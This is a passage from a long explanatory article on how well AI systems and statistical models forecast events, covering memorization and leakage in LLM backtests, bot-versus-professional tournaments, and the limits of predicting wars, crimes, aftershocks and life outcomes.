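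The leaked pages also influence the models' reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits models' explanations into claims and estimates how much each contributed to the forecast. The questions resolved after the training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. With date-filtered search, 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind the forecasts still came from information published too late. Without search, the figure was below 1%.

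Stated training cutoffs are not strict either. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Companies can also add recent facts to the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, as long as those instructions don't change after release.

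Finally, a model may score well by copying human forecasts. On the prediction market Manifold, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the market price can match the crowd without any forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the price and measuring how much they improve on it.

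### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Researchers often test for memory by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it memorized the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison cannot separate memory from legitimate knowledge of more recent events. A model trained on data up to December has that month's polls and prices to draw on, so it should do better on a January event than on one in June, even if it memorized neither outcome.

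They demonstrated the problem with five leading models and questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so it could not have memorized the answers. They then split the questions at the middle date and measured how much the model improved on the crowd's Brier score in each half. For four of the five models, the improvement was significantly larger in the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized outcomes.

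This result depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate. To support that assumption, Zhang and Stadie compared the five models over the same dates and found that all their gaps shrank together. The experiment does not prove that fresher knowledge caused the gaps, because the later questions might also have been harder for models relative to the crowd. The usual check is unreliable under either explanation.

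Suppose a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15. Without memory, its score might have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot narrow this range, however many questions the test contains. The high end of the range is implausible, since always answering 50% gives 0.25. But if memory had lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.15, the model would look skilled even though it forecasts no better than always answering 50%.

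The proof also means that a model can have leakage even if it scores similarly on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the earlier questions were harder, memory could have raised its scores on them to match its scores on the later questions.

### How much does partial memory help?

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory as a pull from the model's honest forecast h towards the outcome y. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no memory to 1 for complete memory, the model's forecast is

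p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives the remaining error:

p − y = (1 − w)(h − y)

Squaring the error gives the new Brier score, which is (1 − w)² times the honest score. The share of the honest score that memory removes is therefore

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so half the leaked signal produces 75% of the full inflation. With w = 0.3, it produces 51%. For example, suppose that without the leak a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A pull of 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score to 0.09, removing 0.27 of the 0.36.

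Memory helps most with surprising outcomes. If a model with no memory of the outcome would have given 90% to what happened, its Brier score would have been 0.01, so remembering the outcome could improve the score by at most 0.01. An average leakage rate across all questions can therefore badly understate the problem, because a model that remembers a few surprising outcomes can gain far more than one that remembers many predictable ones.

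Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that the outcomes were removed from the second copy's data. The data included news-style documents about forecasting questions, and the researchers randomly varied the number of documents for each of 988 questions from 0 to 64. On questions with no documents, the two copies did equally well. A single document improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

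With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these differences within the margin of error but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model retained less of the documents' content. The formula also assumes that memory always makes a forecast more accurate, although a model could confuse an event with a similar one and become less accurate as a result.

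### Measuring memory with outside information

One way to separate skill from memory is to check whether scores change abruptly at a model's known training cutoff. The model's general knowledge should become stale gradually, while its memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. If the average Brier score worsened from 0.15 for questions resolving just before the cutoff to 0.21 for those resolving just after it, stale knowledge could hardly explain the difference. This method measures memory only near the cutoff, and it can miss some even there, because newspapers keep writing about an event for months and the model may have read little about outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff.

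The other remedy is to compare the tested model with a clean model, whose training ended too early for it to know any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's average score worsens from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 afterwards, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. Fresher knowledge and changes in difficulty would account for 0.04 of the tested model's 0.06 change, leaving 0.02 as the estimated effect of memory. The tested model's adjusted score for the earlier period is then 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.

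The clean model must benefit from fresh knowledge as much as the tested model does, but it does not have to be equally good. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately compared Qwen3.5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated effect of memory rose to 0.055. They found no significant effect with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar pattern of scores.

The two methods found little evidence of memory in current models. Tests of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 against models with later cutoffs showed no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. Comparisons with GPT-5 also found no significant memory effect in Qwen3.5 or four other leading models, although all five had looked suspicious before the adjustment.

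These tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so all of them would probably have missed a leak of 0.04. The best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked differed by only 0.027, so memory of the outcomes could change the order of a leaderboard even if its effect were too small for these tests to detect.

A more sensitive comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest scores with the scores of forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% range of 0.057 to 0.124. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes, but the size of this effect is uncertain because jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at dates that were not cutoffs, and in the experiment with planted leaks, the jump was about twice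 the true average effect.

The jump method worked as expected where contamination was already well documented. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the first-attempt success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fell by about 9 percentage points at the model's own cutoff.

### Most trading papers do not control for memory

Memory is especially likely to distort backtests of trading strategies, because a model that remembers which shares rose can seem skilled at picking them. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. He published his hypotheses and coding rules before reading the papers for the audit.

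The median test covered 12 months, and 18 papers used six months or less. About half the papers did not deduct trading costs. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those did not control for leakage.

The 98% figure partly reflects how the 51 papers were selected, because most papers that tested after the cutoff are not among them. Of all 75 papers, 54 (72%) had no control; 24 of these mentioned the problem and 30 did not. Some of the 54 may still have had clean tests, since many papers did not give enough information to tell. Even so, the audit shows that readers usually cannot rule out memory.

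A year is also a short test. Among the 13 papers that gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. If about 25 worthless strategies were tested over one year, the best would be expected to reach that level by luck. Only 17 of the 75 papers either disclosed the number of strategies tried or corrected for it.

The audit covers one curated collection of papers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field. Language models coded the papers, and a program checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the paper, but not that the model had interpreted it correctly. A second round of coding on 18 papers agreed with the first at least 89% of the time on each item. Zhang sells research tools in this area, which gives him an interest in finding faults, but he published the codes and quotations and reported that three of his five hypotheses had failed.

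### Professionals against bots

In prospective tests, forecasters record their predictions before the events happen, so they cannot be remembering the outcomes. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of these tests in which forecasting bots compete with paid professionals who have excellent records on the site. In the spring of 2026, ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

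Metaculus also avoided choosing the bot team with hindsight. It ranked the bots on 198 other scored questions and used the top ten as the team. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. When the event happened, the team's score was

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, while −20 means the bots gave the event about a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%.

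*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest season. The p-value was 0.935, so the gap is no evidence that either team was better.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
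| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and 2026. Either team could have a true lead of several points, but a professional advantage as large as the one in 2025 is no longer plausible on questions like these.

The result applies to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the spring, Metaculus ran its own simple bots, which used a standard search and a prompt of about 30 lines. The best of them came 18th out of 173. A good score therefore depends on both the language model and the system built around it.

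Results from an open competition are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the rankings are public.

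### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One-sided tests of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

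This comparison is less direct than the one by Metaculus because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but the institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and half from prediction markets. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these also come down to looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the example supports its point. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said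 About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can make several attempts, which increases the chance that one attempt does well by luck.

Copying the market price is a bigger concern. ForecastBench shows competitors the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and it showed the price to the superforecasters too. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored little better than they would have by always answering 50%. With the price, they scored much better, but still worse than if they had submitted it unchanged.

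Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test was hard because the due-date price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen. A forecaster that copied the older price would have scored slightly worse than the due-date price.

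Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a significant lead, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had singled them out before his analysis. Without it, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human reference group, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already ranked highly on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result is also based on only 57 resolved market questions.

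### Can AI forecasters beat a betting market?

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four AI systems against bookmakers. They asked each system for the probabilities of a win, draw or loss about 24 hours before each of the 104 matches. The systems could search the web and bet up to $100 of imaginary money per match. The Brier scores in the table add the squared errors for all three results, so giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

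| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on money bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.469 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | −18% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | +10% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | +4% |
| $100 on the favourite every time | – | +10% |

None of the four systems beat the bookmakers' Brier score, although three came so close that 104 matches were too few to show a difference. The systems chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities followed the betting odds almost exactly. Claude cited betting odds in every forecast, so at least some of this accuracy came from using those odds.

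The betting returns are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Grok bet on the favourite in 95% of matches, and its 10% return was no better than the return from always backing the favourite. Favourites won slightly more often than their odds implied. Even with equal stakes on every favourite, luck typically moves the return on 104 bets by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

Tests that hide the market price better show what the systems can do independently. Tao and colleagues gave five language models saved search results for 144 prediction-market questions, with prices removed. Just before the events, the models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market (lower is better). Without search results, all five scored worse than 0.25. The models therefore got useful information from the pages, but less than the traders had. A language model reviewed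 the largest gaps and attributed nearly three times as much of the difference to missing public information as to misreading, so better searching might help.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a backtest with stronger protection against leakage. The questions were set on 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. The models could search pages archived before that date and live web pages that another model had screened for later information. On the 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading systems matched the market, and the best three did slightly better.

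With only 54 questions, a slight lead could easily be luck. The screening was good but not perfect, and Wang and colleagues disclose that a person or program that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions. Together, these results and the live results suggest that the best systems are close to market accuracy on some kinds of question, but not that they reliably beat it.

### What the live tests leave open

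Live tests measure how well a system forecasts the questions people chose to ask, which are not a random sample of future events. These questions usually have a clear answer within weeks or months. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Polymarket's questions lean towards sport and cryptocurrency. Skill on such questions may not carry over to a new epidemic, or to an event that nobody thought to ask about.

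An average Brier score can also hide poor performance on rare events. Suppose half of 100 questions concern events with a 50% chance and the other half events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows only the base rate for the others, scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but improves the average on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. For a health office worried about rare outbreaks, the first forecaster would be far more useful.

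A small set of questions is less informative than its size suggests when many of them depend on the same event. In September 2024, dozens of questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A cautious forecaster would have allowed for both results, but one who treated a particular candidate's victory as certain would have scored extremely well if that candidate won and badly otherwise. When many systems compete, the winner may have been overconfident and guessed right.

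Choosing the Metaculus bot team based on separate questions reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The qualifying questions came from the same season as the contest, so a lucky guess about one major event could have helped a bot on both sets of questions. Metaculus gives less weight to some related qualifying questions for this reason. Two close results in a row are better evidence than one because the second season had new events.

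### Why trading profits are weaker evidence

The trading profits that readers hear about are a biased sample, because people who lose money have little reason to come forward. These profits might still seem more convincing than tournament scores, because traders risk real money and cannot profit from remembering the past.

Suppose 1,000 people without any skill each bet $1,000 at even odds, then stake their whole balance on each of nine more such bets. On average, about one of them will win all ten and finish with just over $1 million. A journalist who saw only the winner's genuine account statement could not tell that person from a skilled forecaster. Even a lasting profit may come from reacting faster than other traders or exploiting price differences between markets, rather than from better forecasts. Companies that sell AI forecasts also have a commercial reason to publicize good results.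 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges that readers may be sceptical of AI startups' claims about themselves, but reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

Studies that report every bet avoid this selection, and their results are less impressive. Tao and colleagues simulated a dollar bet each time a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 percentage points. All the models lost money if they sold at the next update. Gemini 3.8 Flash made no significant profit when it could see the prices and choose its own trades. These were general-purpose models with a simple trading set-up. A specialist company might do better, but a reader would need its complete trading record to know.

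## How well can wars, crimes and other rare events be predicted from open data?

Models built on open data are fairly good at identifying places where war or crime is likely, because both tend to recur where they have happened before. They are much worse at predicting when a peaceful country will go to war or where a burglary will happen on a given night. In several fields, complex models have barely beaten simple rules once researchers tested them properly. AI has done far better with hurricanes, but wars and crimes lack most of the conditions that made this possible.

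### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a conflict begins in 1% of 10,000 country-months, where a country-month is one country observed for one month. A detector catches 90% of the 100 months in which a conflict begins and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. It raises 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. If b is the base rate, s the share of events the detector catches and f the share of ordinary cases it flags, then

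share of alarms that are right = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

If a conflict began in half the months in the test data, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. At a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to flag only 0.9% of ordinary months, down from 10%, and still catch 90% of the conflicts for half its alarms to be right.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 8%. A response that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above C/L. An 8% risk of war may justify sending a mediator but not evacuating a city, so users need to know how likely each alarm is to be right.

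Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots s against f as the threshold for an alarm changes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random month in which a conflict begins than to a random month in which none does. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a detector that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", the AUC is the average of s and 1 − f, which is 0.90 in the example. It stays at 0.90 whether conflicts begin in half the months or in 1% of them, although the share of alarms that are correct falls from 90% to 8%.

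Average precision is more revealing than AUC. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and average precision averages it over thresholds that catch few, many or all of the events. Random guessing has an average precision of about the base rate. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) gives both scores for a 2019 version of VIEWS, an early-warning system for political violence run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. With data on past conflict, VIEWS had an AUC of 0.892 and an average precision of 0.225. Adding social and geographic data raised the AUC to 0.923 but the average precision only to 0.227. The extra data probably mainly helped rank quiet places against one another, which is of little use to someone deciding where to send help. The study's own model used four measures of past and nearby conflict and came within 0.017 of the full system on AUC and 0.007 on average precision.

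### Civil war models after correction

The best-known failure in conflict prediction came from leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that had a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. Those four, all from leading journals, were also the only ones in which the researchers found errors. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers, and in the fourth the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

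Three of the four errors involved imputation, or filling gaps in the data with estimates. Suppose a country's income for 2005 is missing, and a program estimates it from the rest of the data set, including the fact that the country was at war that year. The estimate will probably be low because countries at war tend to be poor. A model that uses this estimate to predict war is then using information derived from the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan found that complex models picked up such accidental patterns more easily than logistic regression did, so the gains from the leak looked like a benefit of complexity. The fourth paper used predictors that were stand-ins for the outcome.

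Rare events also provide few cases for testing a model. One of the other papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set containing 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.95, which runs from mediocre to excellent, and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the paper. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

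A blog post about what seems to be an early version of this work, *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), reports that the corrected models also failed to beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before, and peace everywhere else. That rule scores well because many wars last for years, but it can never predict a new one. A model with the same overall score could therefore be more useful, so researchers should score predictions of new wars separately.

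Leakage also affects fields besides civil war research. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

### Can complex models beat simple rules?

The VIEWS team has run two competitions in which teams had to submit their forecasts before the events. In the first, they predicted changes in monthly conflict deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that combining all the models gave significantly better forecasts than the average single model. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports of the same competition that, on common measures of error, most of the models did worse than a rule that always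 predicts no change. The organizers' two reports are compatible because a few models did beat that rule, and the average model is easier to beat than the rule.

Simple rules are hard to beat here because most places have no conflict deaths in a given month. Hegre and colleagues report that no one died in state-based conflict, the kind the competition covers, in 87% of country-months and in 99% of months for grid cells about 55 km wide. A single best guess is therefore nearly always close to zero, even where there is a small risk of disaster. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths. For the second competition, the organizers therefore asked for probabilities across the full range of possible death tolls. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025.

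*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these entries. The entry first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, then separately estimates how many would die if anyone did. The table gives backtest results for cells in Africa and the Middle East. The score measures how far the forecast probabilities were from the actual death toll, and lower is better. The last two columns show results for two rules from a family that VIEWS calls "conflictology". Both rules treat each death toll from 12 recent months as an equally likely outcome.

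| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues' model | Always predict zero | Recent tolls, same cell | Recent tolls, cell and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 |

The model did best every year, but its lead over the best simple rule ranged from 10% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. In 2021 and 2022, during the war in northern Ethiopia, predicting zero deaths everywhere scored within 2% of the model. A few cells with very high death tolls dominate the average. Across the six years, the model's score correlated with the number of deaths at 0.99998, so the score mostly reflects how deadly the year was.

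Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such small differences can still reflect real improvements, because nearly all cells are empty and easy to predict. They support this with a simulation and a comparison limited to countries and years with some violence, where their models clearly beat the simple rules. Their defence is reasonable, and the restricted comparison is also more relevant to an aid agency.

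The live results are less clear. In February 2025, seven months into the forecast period, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that the organizers' Conflictology benchmark led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells. Since a benchmark is not a contribution, it is unclear whether their models beat Conflictology. The benchmark predicts well when wars continue steadily but poorly when a large war ends. It did worst in the 2023 backtest, when it still predicted deaths from the Ethiopian war, which had ended in November 2022.

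Mittermaier and colleagues found their models better at predicting where people would die than when. In one grid cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, many people died after the model had put the chance of any deaths below 1%. Poverty and terrain make some places more dangerous than others, but they change too slowly to help predict the month. Often the only data that are both detailed and fast-changing concern past violence, which gives little warning of a first outbreak. Predicting location can still be useful. According to PRIO, Håvard Hegre, who directs VIEWS, says its forecasts can help people on the ground decide where to send attention and resources.

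### What news databases count

Most conflict models depend on databases of events compiled largely from news reports. GDELT, one of the largest, uses software to scan the world's news and code each event by its type and participants. Nemkova (2026) notes in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* that GDELT can store several rows for one event, one for each pair of participants and each type of event. A clash between three armed groups can therefore look like several clashes. Rows about the same clash also cause leakage if they end up in both the training and test data.

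Uneven news coverage is a larger problem. Nemkova counted distinct web addresses in GDELT to avoid the repeated rows, then divided the count by the number of events in ACLED, a separate database of political violence and protest. Across 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026, the ratio ranged from 0.29 English-language articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but only 4.2 per event. These ratios are rough because ACLED also relies partly on news, and one agency report can appear at many addresses. Still, a model that treated the number of articles as a measure of violence would badly underestimate the war in Myanmar. Comparing each country only with its own past would help, but coverage can also change within a country, for example when a newspaper closes its local office or reporters leave to cover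 a war elsewhere.

Counts of AI incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, have the same weakness. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56% from the year before. The figures came from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases mainly from news reports. If the incidents were independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an increase of 84, which is more than four times its standard error of about 20. But a reported count combines three quantities:

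reported incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A 56% rise could therefore occur even while AI systems were becoming safer. If use doubled and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. If reports rose only because journalists became more interested in AI, the true number of incidents may not have changed. Such a database can show that a kind of harm has occurred and gives a minimum number of cases. Estimating a trend in risk would also require figures on use and a stable rule about what people must report, as airlines have for accidents.

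### Can language models predict wars?

A language model can read articles instead of counting them, but early tests on conflict data gave poor results. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 2 could predict if conflict in five countries would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent in each month from 2020 to 2024. For Somalia, GPT-4 chose the right label only 17% of the time, but it was right 83% of the time when the researchers derived the label from its estimate of the number of deaths. The 83% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the other scores for Somalia are exactly what a forecaster would get by giving the same label every month. Adding news summaries and recent death counts cut GPT-4's average error from 176 to 97 deaths for Iran but raised it from 326 to 363 for Somalia.

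In Nemkova's 2026 study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 predicted whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%, given only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage. GPT-4o never predicted it in the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. Over all 660 test cases, a logistic regression using eleven measures of recent violence scored 0.402 on F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that were predicted. Llama scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as always predicting escalation.

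Nemkova concludes that language models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them. The identical answers support this, but the comparison with logistic regression is unfair because only the regression saw recent death counts. In a second test, the language models received three months of event counts, and their overall scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. This failure is more serious, although the models still lacked the death counts that defined the target. The regression was not very good either, since only 29% of its alarms in the least-covered countries were right, while escalation occurred in 25% of all cases there.

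Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested newer models on the war that began on 28 February 2026 with Israeli and US strikes on Iran. The war started after the models' training cutoffs. At each of 11 points in its first days, the models received only news published by then. They answered 42 verifiable questions in total. They reasoned more reliably about economic and logistical effects than about political leaders' intentions, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. Li and colleagues stress that the study was not a forecasting benchmark. They chose the 11 points knowing that each had been a turning point, so the study cannot measure how often the models would have raised false alarms in crises that did not escalate.

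None of these studies puts the best current systems through a live test of predicting wars. Such systems nearly matched professional forecasters in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, but its questions were of many kinds.

### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crimes were likely. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), published jointly by The Markup and Wired, checked the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. The reporters examined 23,631 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each was for a type of crime in a place that police did not patrol at the time. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of that type of crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

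The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives a good reason for leaving patrolled places out of the test. If an officer visits a place and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the officer deterred the criminal. However, officers may have visited the places they thought most dangerous, which would leave the safer ones in the test.

A success rate this low is weak support for sending an officer to each predicted place, but it does not show whether the software was better than chance. Suppose a city has 700 areas, each the size of a predicted place, and 200 burglaries a year. A randomly chosen area would have a burglary on about 0.08% of days, so a success rate of 0.1% would be only slightly better than guessing, while 0.8% would be ten times better. A fair test would also compare the software with a list of the places that had the most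 crime the year before, which any police department could make itself.

### A deep network and two parameters

PredPol adapted its method from a statistical model of earthquake aftershocks, because one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Aftershock research also has a clear example of a complex model that did no better than a simple one. In 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cells 5 km across, and the network estimated each cell's chance of an aftershock from calculated changes in stress. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a stress measure that seismologists commonly used.

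The next year, Mignan and Broccardo got about the same AUC from a logistic regression with two parameters. A version based on how far the fault had slipped and each cell's distance from it did just as well. Aftershocks cluster near the fault, and two numbers capture most of that pattern. The network had beaten a weak baseline. DeVries and colleagues had already reported that a few simple measures of stress explained nearly all of the network's predictions, so its main use may have been to help researchers find better simple measures. The AUC also doesn't measure how many of the cells the network flagged had an aftershock.

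### How predictable are individual lives?

The largest public test of predicting life outcomes also found only a small advantage for complex models. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The data included 12,942 variables for each family. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and its level of material hardship. The organizers gave them the outcomes for half the families and held back the rest.

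On held-out families, the best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the squared errors were 20% smaller than those from predicting the average for everyone, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller. With an R² of 0.05, the typical error is about 2.5% smaller. The best entries were only slightly better than a benchmark that used four variables, three about the mother and one measured at age nine that was closely related to the outcome.

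The teams' predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the actual outcomes, which suggests that the methods were finding whatever signal the data contained. This does not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable, because the teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families and, with nearly 13,000 variables, could easily have missed weak effects. A larger study, or one that recorded events between the ages of nine and 15, might do better. But the result is a good reason to doubt claims that a large file on a child can be used to predict how that child's life will turn out.

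### Why hurricanes are easier

Hurricane forecasting shows how much AI can achieve under better conditions. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* in August that its model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement it equates to roughly ten years of progress in meteorology. The company also reported record accuracy for storms' strength and wind structure. The one-day gain is over earlier models, not over the official US forecasts, which experts at the National Hurricane Center prepare by consulting many models.

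Forecasting a hurricane's track five days ahead differs from predicting the start of a war because satellites can already see the storm. The closest equivalent in conflict research is predicting the course of a war already under way, which models also do better than predicting its start. Predicting which town a hurricane will hit next September would be a rare-event problem like predicting the start of a war, and nobody can do it well.

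Hurricane forecasting has other advantages over predicting wars. The laws that govern air and water do not change, whereas a new weapon or alliance can change how wars begin. Weather agencies have decades of measurements covering the whole globe, so a model can learn how air moves from ordinary days as well as from hurricanes. Forecasters issue a new track forecast every six hours during a storm and can check it within days, while someone who predicts civil wars may see only a handful of new ones each year.

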